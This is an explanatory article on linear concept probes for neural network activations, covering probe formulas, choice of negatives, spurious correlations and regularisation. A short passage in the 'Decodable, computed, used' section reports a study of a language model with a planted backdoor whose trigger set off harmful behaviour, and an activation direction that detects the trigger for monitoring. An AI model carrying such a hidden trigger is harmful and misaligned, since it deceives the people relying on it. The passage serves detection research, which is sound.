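# Linear concept probes on neural network activations: how to run them and what their results show

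## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from the internal numbers of a neural network. Researchers pick a property that people have a name for, such as "this photograph contains a car" or "this word is a noun", and test whether a weighted sum of those numbers can identify which inputs have it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Probes take little compute to run, but it is easy to read too much into their results.

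A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, called its activation, for a given input. The activations of one layer form a vector h of d numbers, where d is the layer width. The layer therefore represents each input as a point in d-dimensional space, and different layers arrange the same inputs differently. Here, a concept is a property of inputs that people define and can label.

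The network's weights do not change while the researcher fits the probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, which do not alter what they measure.

### The formula and the procedure

For a concept that is either present or absent, the probe computes a score and passes it through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

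$$s = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number called the bias, and p is the probability the probe assigns to the concept being present.

For example, a probe for the concept "contains a car" on a layer of three units might have the fitted values w = (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) and b = −1.0. One photograph gives the activations (2.0, 0.5, 1.0). Its score is 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe predicts a car. A second photograph gives (0.4, 1.2, 0.6). Its score is 0.6 − 2.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −2.5, and σ(−2.5) is about 0.08, so the probe predicts no car.

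The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary through activation space, which is a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3, and a hyperplane if d is larger. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so researchers also read it as the concept direction, along which evidence for the concept grows. Changing the bias shifts the boundary without rotating it. The sigmoid does not affect which side of the boundary an input falls on. The probe can only measure an input's position along one direction and compare it with a cut-off. For concepts with several classes, such as parts of speech, the probe has one weight vector and one bias per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to many classes.

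To run a probe, a researcher labels a set of inputs for the concept, passes them through the frozen network and saves the activations of the chosen layer. Saving them takes disk space but makes fitting the probe much faster, because it takes many passes over the data. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second through the network but about 6,000 per second from stored activations. The researcher then sets some examples aside and fits w and b on the rest by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. This problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss than the best solution. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on the held-out examples, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by memorising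 them.

The researcher then trains a new probe at each subsequent layer. The resulting curve of accuracy against depth is usually more informative than the accuracy at any single layer. Some studies also measure how accuracy changes during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for 12 linguistic concepts at each layer of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points in the models' training.

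### From output classes to chosen concepts

In a critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to language research in 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image classifiers and named the trained classifiers "probes". They used the network's own output classes as labels, to see how close each layer was to the final answer.

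On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, falling at almost every step between. Training does not directly push the middle layers to make classes linearly separable, because the loss acts directly only on the final layer. Part of the fall may come from the set-up, because Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to a single number before fitting the probe, which gave it 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 after the last block. The comparison is cleaner among layers with the same number of channels, and the error fell there too, from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels and from 0.41 to 0.31 across the last three, with 2,048 channels.

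They also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a shortcut past the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits and its loss looked normal, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

Alain and Bengio noted that a probe can use any set of labels, not only the network's output classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied this idea to image classifiers. A user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped things, along with a pool of random photographs. A linear classifier separates the two sets using a layer's activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept direction, which they called a concept activation vector (CAV). The concepts they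 tried included colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes the networks had learned to output. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

Held-out accuracy was high throughout the network for colour probes and improved in the higher layers for object probes. Kim and colleagues warned that even a set of images chosen at random yields a CAV. This applies to every probe, because the fitting procedure always returns some w, whether or not the examples have anything in common.

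### Ease of reading, not amount of information

A linear probe measures how well a linear function of a layer's activations can predict a concept. This is different from how much information the layer holds about the concept, which information theory defines as the mutual information between the activations and the concept.

The mutual information between a concept C and a layer's activations A is

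$$I(C;A) = H(C) - H(C \mid A)$$

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before anyone looks at the activations, in bits, and H(C | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Alain and Bengio's example is a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion, a question worth at most one bit. A layer computes its activations from the layer before it and from nothing else. By the data processing inequality, a processing step of this kind can preserve or destroy information about the lion but never add any:

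$$I(C;\text{image}) \;\ge\; I(C;\text{layer 1}) \;\ge\; I(C;\text{layer 2}) \;\ge\; \dots$$

So the information can only fall with depth. Yet the probes on ResNet-50 got better with depth.

A linear probe can fail on a concept even when the activations fully determine it. Suppose a layer has two units, each outputting 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one unit is on". A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b is correct on the two negative cases only if b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and on the two positive cases only if w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, while adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no weights and bias satisfy all four conditions. If a later layer has a unit that turns on exactly when one of the two is on, a linear probe on that layer can classify every case correctly, even though the layer contains no more information than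 the earlier one. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took this argument further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. If no two different sentences give the same vectors, which is nearly certain when the vectors range over a continuous space, then one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Computing either one from the other can't add information, so both must contain exactly the same amount of information about any linguistic property. A perfect probe would therefore teach us nothing about BERT, only about language.

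Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. The initial uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT's vectors, which was non-linear, left 0.23 bits unresolved, against 0.39 for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In Basque the order reversed, with 0.36 bits left for BERT and 0.29 for fastText. But BERT's vector cannot contain less information about part of speech than fastText's, because it determines the word and hence the fastText vector. The researchers attribute the reversal to the finite training set, from which the probe could not learn the mapping it needed. Even with strong probes, they had measured how much a classifier could learn to extract from about 73,000 labelled words.

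They proposed that probing should measure ease of extraction, but left others to define it. For estimating information, they recommended the best-performing probe, however complex, against the common preference for simple ones. Linear probes provide one definition of ease, and a good reason to choose it is that a unit in an ordinary network layer begins by computing the same formula as the probe, a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a bias. A single unit reading a layer could therefore pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can read from it.

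### Directions, and too few of them

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues define it as two claims. The first is that the projection of h onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The second is that adding the direction to h shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works this way, and h is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by its current strength. In the weak version, only some concepts do. Linear probes succeed on many models and concepts, which supports at least the first claim of the weak version. Their success doesn't test the second claim, because fitting a probe changes nothing in the network. Barez and colleagues list three objections to the strong version: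 non-linear interactions between features, features spread over several interacting subspaces, and algorithms that networks implement through non-linear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

A layer of width d has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent far more than d features (properties of the input). Superposition means storing more features than the layer has units, along directions that overlap. For example, three features fit into two units if their directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A probe along the first direction outputs 1 when only the first feature is active. When only the second is active, it outputs −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. If all three are active at once, the vectors cancel and the probe outputs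 0, the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active together, and it works better in wide layers, which have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions. There are known bounds on how many features a layer of a given width can expose to linear probes, and they matter most for small networks. Superposition would also explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models and that such mixed units can arise without it.

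### Decodable, computed, used

Reports of probe results often conflate three claims: that a probe can decode a concept from a layer, that the network computed the concept, and that the network uses it.

A linear probe tests whether a concept is linearly decodable, meaning that the probe predicts the concept on examples it was not trained on, and does so better than suitable controls. Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 on a language model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally until a trigger in the prompt set off harmful behaviour. A single direction in its activations separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt ranks above a random untriggered one. A monitor can use such a direction to raise an alarm whether or not the model's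 harmful behaviour depends on it.

A probe can find a concept that the network did not compute, because the concept may already have been readable from the input. For example, the average redness of a photograph is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a probe that finds "red" in the tenth layer may be detecting information that was just as easy to read from the pixels. Untrained layers can also make a concept easier to read. In Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, passing the images through layers of random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. To argue that a network learned a concept, a researcher therefore has to compare the probe with one trained on the raw input and one trained on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. It is also hard to tell from probe accuracy when a network learns a concept. Wang and colleagues tracked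 how strongly the gradients of the training loss concentrated on each concept's directions. This concentration first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B.

A linear probe can't show whether the network uses the concept, because that depends on the network's later layers, which the probe doesn't examine. The researcher fits w to saved activations without using the network's output, and information can remain in a layer even if no later computation uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention, in which the researcher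 deliberately changes the activations and checks whether the output changes.

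## Choosing the concept's examples and the negatives

The fitting procedure finds a weight vector that separates two sets of activations, whatever they contain, so in practice the negatives define the concept as much as the positives do. If every positive example shows a car on a road and the negatives show kitchens and beaches, a probe that detects roads will fit the labels as well as one that detects cars.

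### From a concept to a labelled set

Researchers label examples by rule or by hand. A rule works perfectly when the concept has an exact definition. For example, a short program can determine whether the king is in check in any chess position. For photographs, rules are usually approximate. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), a paper on CAVs for image classifiers, suggests defining "red" by the 100 images with the highest intensity in the red channel. White pixels also have full red intensity, so the rule may collect snow and white walls along with red objects. Subtracting the average of the green and blue channels from the red channel would help.

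Most object and texture concepts need human labels, so their example sets are small. A common source is Broden, a collection of images in which annotators marked objects, parts and textures. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), a typical Broden concept has about 50 examples.

Fifty example images can easily share something besides the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the direction for "hedge" in ResNet-50 was among the closest to the direction for "sidewalk". Many of their hedge photographs showed a hedge beside a path or road. They also probed for dark borders in photographs of skin, and the probe's largest weights were at the top of the image. Flipping the examples at random raised the probe's accuracy, which suggests that the original set had favoured borders on one side.

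Class balance affects what an accuracy score means. If 5% of the test examples are positive, a probe that labels every example negative is 95% accurate. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, chance accuracy is 50%, but the score doesn't show how well the probe will do where the concept is rare. If the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a probe that is right on 80% of positives and 80% of negatives gives about 25 false alarms for every correct detection. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* also recommends balance across the network's output classes. If most of the striped images show zebras, the probe may detect zebras rather than stripes.

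Near-duplicates should stay together when examples are split into training and held-out sets. If frames of one video, crops of one photograph or positions from one chess game end up in both sets, the probe can score well by recognising the source. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from 20 fine-tuned copies of a language model, four for each of five hidden concepts. The probes predicted the hidden concept well, but activations from the same copy appeared in both sets. As the paper acknowledges, the probes may have picked up signatures of individual copies as well as the concept. Training on three copies per concept and testing on the fourth would show whether the probes can predict the concept without relying on those signatures.

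### Random, hard and matched negatives

Random negatives are inputs drawn from a general pool. Hard negatives lack the concept but contain things that usually appear with it, such as roads without cars when the concept is "car". A matched negative is a hard negative built for one positive, such as the same street with the car removed.

The difference is easiest to see with a difference-of-means probe. Its direction is the mean activation of the positives minus that of the negatives. Suppose a layer has three units that respond to car bodywork, wheels and road surface, and that the car photographs have mean activations of 1, 1 and 0.9 on them.

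| Negatives | Their mean activations | Resulting direction | What the probe tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | (1, 0.9, 0.7) | Is this a typical car scene? |
| Empty roads | (0, 0, 0.9) | (1, 1, 0) | Is there a vehicle? |
| Lorries on roads | (0, 1, 0.9) | (1, 0, 0) | Is the vehicle a car? |

The positives are the same in every row. With random negatives, the road unit gets a weight of 0.7. An empty road then scores 0.63, almost three times the 0.23 of an average random photograph, although neither contains a car. An average car photograph scores much higher, at 2.53. Hard negatives remove from the probe whatever they share with the positives, including wheels if the negatives are lorries. But lorries alone would be a poor choice for a general car detector, because the training data would include no scenes such as kitchens, and the probe's scores on those scenes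 would be unconstrained.

Some studies use the examples of other concepts as negatives. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, does this with a difference-of-means direction. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses the term "relative CAV" for a direction that points from one concept towards another. Using another concept's examples as negatives is sensible for a question like "is this a car or a lorry?", but the resulting direction depends on both concepts, so its name should include both.

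Direct comparisons of different kinds of negatives are more common in work that trains whole encoders than in work on probes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained a text encoder to compare answers to questions. The encoder's mean AUROC was 0.679 before training, 0.705 after training with negatives from other questions, and 0.759 after training with negatives from the same question. Answers to different questions often differ in topic, so the encoder could separate them without comparing what they claimed.

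Matched text negatives are easy to make. *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples* (2024) used rules that swap one keyword in a caption, such as "white cat" for "brown cat". *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), which decodes images from brain scans, likewise keeps the scene and changes one object, attribute or relation. It warns against choosing negatives only because they resemble the positive, since a similar caption may not contradict the image. This also applies to probes, where a hard negative that contains the concept is mislabeled. If the images are edited, the probe may also detect traces of the editing.

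### Why probes favour strong correlated features

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the concept in the data without being part of it. For example, a probe for cars often uses the road even when the car itself predicts the label better. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

Researchers usually fit probes with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose the background shifts the activations by 5 units and the concept shifts them by 1. To move the score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the background, at a cost of 0.04, or a weight of 1 on the concept, at a cost of 1. The background is 25 times cheaper. In general, if λₖ is the variance of the activations along their k-th principal direction and vₖ is the probe's weight after rescaling that direction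 to unit variance, the penalty is

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

so the fit favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. The same preference appears without a penalty when a hyperplane can separate the training examples perfectly and gradient descent does the fitting.

Whitening rescales the activations so that every λₖ equals 1. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the probe handles worst, by 13.5 percentage points. They found no significant gain on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the spurious cue is a negation word. Whitening helps when the spurious feature is also the high-variance one, but researchers rarely know this beforehand, whereas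 better negatives directly reduce the correlation between the concept and the spurious feature.

### A probe trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far correlated features alone can take a probe. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took activations from the first block of its last stage. From Broden they selected the 148 object concepts that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area. For each concept they proceeded as follows:

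1. Fit a standard probe by logistic regression on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on a reserve of other images that lack the concept, and keep those it wrongly classifies as positive until there are 50.
3. Fit a second probe with the same settings. Its "positives" are the 50 false positives, and its negatives are the original 50.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, 100 with the concept and 100 without it, using the correct labels.
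5. Scale both weight vectors to length 1 and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The paper's pseudocode passes the whole reserve to the second fit, but the text and diagram specify passing only the false positives, and anyone repeating the experiment should do that.

The standard probes averaged 81%, and the second probes, which were trained without labelled examples of the concept, averaged 74%. Chance is 50%, so the second probes scored 24 points above chance and the standard probes 31. The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" and 0.535 between those for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair of different concepts in the paper.

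For "horse", the second probe's positive set contains no horses, only images that the first probe mistook for horse pictures, many perhaps showing pasture or fences. The second probe can only learn what distinguishes those images from the other negatives, so if it identifies real horse photographs, it must use features that those photographs share with the false positives. The false positives for other concepts are consistent with this, showing roads and buildings for "car", sky for "building", and other animals for "dog". A researcher who saw only an accuracy of 74% might well conclude that the layer represents horses.

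The experiment does not show how much the standard probe relies on these features. Two different cues can each give an accuracy near 80%, so a high score for the second probe does not establish which cue the first one used. Part of the cosine similarity, which is meant to settle this, comes from the design. Both probes use the same 50 negatives, which makes their directions more similar. Step 2 also selects images that score high along the first direction, so the second direction will tend to point the same way even if the first is meaningless. Pairs of different concepts are too low a baseline because they lack that selection step. A better baseline would repeat the whole procedure, starting from a probe fitted to random labels.

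It is also debatable which features count as spurious. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues include any feature that predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. That can include fur and four legs, which are part of how a dog looks, and a probe that finds animals in general has still learned something about dogs. Some false positives may also contain the concept if the annotators missed it. The setup also made shortcuts easy to learn, because the layer had far more units than there were training images (100), the fits used no penalty, and all 148 training sets were perfectly separable. However, many published CAVs were trained on similar numbers of images.

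The second direction can also help to repair the first. If both have length 1, subtracting their shared component gives

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v_{\text{standard}} - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v_{\text{standard}})\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

where v_fp is the direction of the second probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate each direction. For "car", the standard direction produced vegetation and pieces of road, and the corrected one produced much less of both. If the false positives share real parts of the concept, however, the subtraction removes those too. Adding the false positives to the negatives and fitting again is the more cautious repair.

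### Measuring alignment with the concept

Ordinary accuracy could not show whether a probe had detected the concept or its surroundings, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three further measurements. Each tests a different consequence of having found the right direction.

**Hard accuracy** is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random images that lack the concept. A horse probe that relies on pasture should fail when the horse appears against a different background.

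**The segmentation score** measures where in the image the evidence comes from. A convolutional layer outputs several channels at each position of an H × W grid, and the probe's score is a sum over all of them. With the bias b spread evenly, position (h, w) contributes

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{c,h,w}\, z_{c,h,w}$$

where z is the activation and v the weight for channel c at that position. These contributions add up exactly to the probe's score. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline, averaged over images. Maps of the same contributions showed that many probes for "building" drew on the upper corners of the image, possibly to check for sky.

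**Augmentation robustness** measures how far the probe's output moves when the image changes but the concept stays. The changes were horizontal flips, greyscale, noise and new backgrounds. If Δzᵢ is the resulting change in activations for image i and v has length 1,

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}$$

A score of 1 means that every change was perpendicular to the concept direction.

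The table gives averages over five runs with 50 positives and 50 negatives. The segmentation probe learns to match its contributions to the outlines of the objects, and the mixed probe averages the segmentation probe's direction with the standard probe's. In these runs, the standard probe's ordinary accuracy was slightly higher than the 81% above.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
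|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |

Hard accuracy is the most informative column. The standard probe fell from 33 points above chance to 5 points above it, which is stronger evidence that the probe relies on backgrounds than the cosine similarity is. Some of the fall may come from the test, because pasted images look unnatural and may disturb the network's activations in other ways. Even the segmentation probe reached only 59%. Checking whether ResNet-50 still classifies the pasted objects correctly would show how much of the loss comes from the probe.

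The other two columns need baselines. A probe that spread its positive contributions evenly over the image would get a segmentation score equal to the share of the image that the object covers, so 0.161 could be good for a small object and poor for a large one. A low robustness score is a warning, but a high one means little by itself because almost any direction in a wide layer scores close to 1. By the usual approximation for random vectors, a random direction in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.98.

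Using one weight per channel at all positions raised the standard probe's hard accuracy to 0.571. Standard and segmentation probes also improved steadily as the training sets grew from 10 to 250 examples, but difference-of-means probes did not become more accurate. If a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positives, the one image without it barely changes the mean, while logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit that image.

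### How the negatives change a direction's meaning

Nicolson and colleagues studied a related problem, entanglement, in which a direction labelled with one concept also responds to another. They built Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images that each contain four elements whose colour, shape and texture they could control. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and all red elements were triangles. Measured by cosine similarity, the "red" and "triangle" directions had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, their similarity was almost as high as that between repeated fits of the same concept.

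Entanglement can mislead later analysis. In the second version, a standard sensitivity test suggested that "red" made the network more likely to predict striped triangles. But triangles in that version came in every colour, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped ones, so it probably did not rely on red. It is less clear whether the entanglement came from the network or from the examples used to train the probe. The examples of "red" followed the same restrictions as the network's training data, so in the second and third versions they contained only triangles. A probe trained on them could pick up "triangle" along with "red" even if the network represented the two separately.

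The directions for different colours also had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the "red" direction also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and they attributed this to how the network represents colours that exclude each other. The random negatives could produce the same pattern. Suppose the network stores k colours along perpendicular directions of equal length, and the negatives contain all k in equal shares. The difference-of-means direction for red is then the red direction minus the average of all k, and the similarity between any two colours is

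$$\cos(v_{\text{red}}, v_{\text{blue}}) = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the six-colour version of Elements than in the three-colour version. This match is only suggestive, because they used trained classifiers rather than differences of means. But the negatives are a simpler explanation, and researchers can test it by changing the negatives.

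Their medical case compares two kinds of negatives. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and probed it for clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, using 70 images per concept. The probes reached 50–65% accuracy with random skin images as negatives, and 60–75% with images that experts had labelled "absent" for the concept. This rise is surprising because harder negatives usually lower accuracy. The random skin images may have included many that contain the concept. If a share π of the negatives in a balanced test set contains it, even a perfect detector scores only 1 − π/2, or 80% when π is 0.4.

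The "absent" negatives created a different problem, in that directions for opposite concepts often became the most similar to each other. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. With random negatives the pattern disappeared. Nicolson and colleagues suspected the shared negative set, and the algebra for a difference-of-means probe supports them. Let s be the average difference between lesions with either kind of structure and lesions with none, and let r be half the difference between regular and irregular ones. Then

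$$v_{\text{regular}} = s + r, \qquad v_{\text{irregular}} = s - r, \qquad v_{\text{regular}} \cdot v_{\text{irregular}} = \|s\|^2 - \|r\|^2$$

If the presence of any vascular structure affects the activations more than its regularity does, the directions for regular and irregular structures point roughly the same way, and both mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. Using irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones isolates regularity, because the effect the two share cancels out. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither of their negative sets gave clinical directions they could interpret.

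Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, put this dependence in general form. They treat the concept direction as a random vector, because it depends on which examples the researcher happens to draw. For a difference-of-means probe with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

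where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the two sets of activations. The negatives appear in both formulas. Collecting more of them shrinks the second term of the covariance but leaves μ₋ in place, so a large sample from an unsuitable pool gives a stable direction with the wrong meaning. Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice of pool "rather arbitrary". As a worst case, they optimised a direction in the activation space of ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, to shift the apparent influence of a concept on chosen classes. That attack works on activations, so it doesn't measure how far an ordinary change of photographs would move a direction.

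Random variation between draws of negatives is the easier part to control. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a logistic-regression direction falls roughly as 1/N as the number N of random negatives grows, with the positives fixed. Experiments on image, tabular, text and multimodal data showed the same trend. Averaging over s independent draws divides the variance by s, so ten draws of 100 negatives reduce it about as much as one draw of 1,000. Neither larger draws nor averaging removes the uncertainty from having only 50 positives.

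### A procedure for choosing negatives

1. Write down the question, including the alternative: "a car rather than an empty road", or "a regular structure rather than an irregular one". List the features that usually accompany the concept, such as scene, topic, text length or camera.
2. Divide the examples by source into training, selection and test sets before fitting any probe.
3. Draw random negatives from the same sources as the positives and inspect a sample by eye for unlabelled positives.
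4. Fit a first probe and run it on the reserve of negatives in the selection set. Inspect its false positives, correct wrong labels, and add the genuine negatives to the training set.
5. For each important accompanying feature, collect all four combinations: car with road, car without road, road without car, and neither. With equal numbers of each, the road no longer predicts the label. Add matched pairs where editing is reliable.
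6. Refit with several draws of negatives, then report the accuracy for each of the four groups in the test set as well as the average.

The clearest sign of poorly chosen examples or negatives is that the probe is much less accurate on hard negatives than on random ones. Another is that the false positives share an obvious feature, especially if a probe trained on those false positives does almost as well as the original. If probes trained on different samples from the same pool have directions with low cosine similarity, there are too few examples. If those directions agree but change when the negatives come from another pool, a larger sample won't help, and the researcher has to decide which pool matches the question. When opposite concepts have similar directions, it is usually because their probes share a set of negatives. If accuracy is low for a concept that people recognise easily,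 it is worth checking whether the negatives contain examples of the concept before concluding that the layer lacks it.

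## Fitting the probe and choosing the regularisation

After labelling the examples, a researcher chooses a loss, a penalty on the weights and an algorithm to minimise both. These choices often change the probe's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but they can change its direction much more, which matters when researchers use the direction to compare concepts or alter the network.

### Four kinds of linear probe

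Let the label y be +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and let the margin of an example be its label times its score, mᵢ = yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b). The margin is positive when the probe is right and grows with the probe's confidence. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine (SVM) and ridge regression all minimise an average loss plus an L2 penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(m_i) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

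Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. The three probes differ only in the loss ℓ:

| Probe | Loss ℓ(m) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Linear SVM | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression | (1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The logistic loss is the cross-entropy from the first section, and it never reaches zero. The SVM ignores every example with a margin above 1, so only the examples near or beyond the boundary determine its weights. These examples are its support vectors. Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers to predict, so it penalises a confidently correct example with margin 3 as heavily as a wrong one with margin −1. In return, it has an exact solution. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the covariance of each unit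 with the label, then

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} c$$

A difference-of-means probe has no loss to minimise. With h̄₊ and h̄₋ as the mean activations of the positives and negatives, its weights and bias are

$$w = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-, \qquad b = -\,w \cdot \frac{\bar h_+ + \bar h_-}{2}$$

so the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two means. It is closely related to ridge regression. For two classes, c always points along the difference of means, and when λ is very large the ridge solution is approximately c/λ. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the directions of the logistic and SVM probes also tend to the difference of means as the penalty grows. The strength of the penalty therefore sets how far a probe may depart from the difference of means in order to classify better.

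### Separable data and the maximum margin

Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite solution if a hyperplane separates the training examples. Suppose some w and b give every example a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. Doubling w and b doubles every margin and lowers the loss to 0.13, and multiplying them by 10 instead lowers it to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing until the software stops.

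Probing data are often linearly separable. In a layer of width d, a hyperplane can separate up to d + 1 examples however they are labelled, provided the examples are affinely independent. A linear probe on a layer of 2,048 units can therefore separate 100 photographs even if the labels are random.

The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. Once every example is on the correct side, an example with margin m has a loss of roughly e^(−m) and contributes to the gradient in proportion. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, then after the weights grow tenfold the margins are 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. The examples closest to the boundary therefore eventually determine the direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that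 keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. An SVM finds the same direction as its penalty approaches zero, provided that both methods treat the bias the same way.

Gradient descent converges very slowly to its final direction. The remaining gap after t steps shrinks roughly as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If the classes are balanced, the first step from zero weights points along the difference of means. Stopping early therefore gives a direction somewhere between the difference of means and the final direction, and the number of steps acts as an unreported regularisation penalty.

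The choice of optimiser also affects the probe's direction. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. With one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative at (−2, −1), the gradient always points along (2, 1), so gradient descent converges to that direction, which is the maximum-margin one. Adam rescales both weights' steps to the same size and moves along (1, 1) instead. More generally, gradient descent tends to maximise the smallest margin for a given length of the weight vector, while Adam tends to maximise it for a given size of the largest weight. Adam behaves this way while the gradients are well above the small constant it adds to its divisor.

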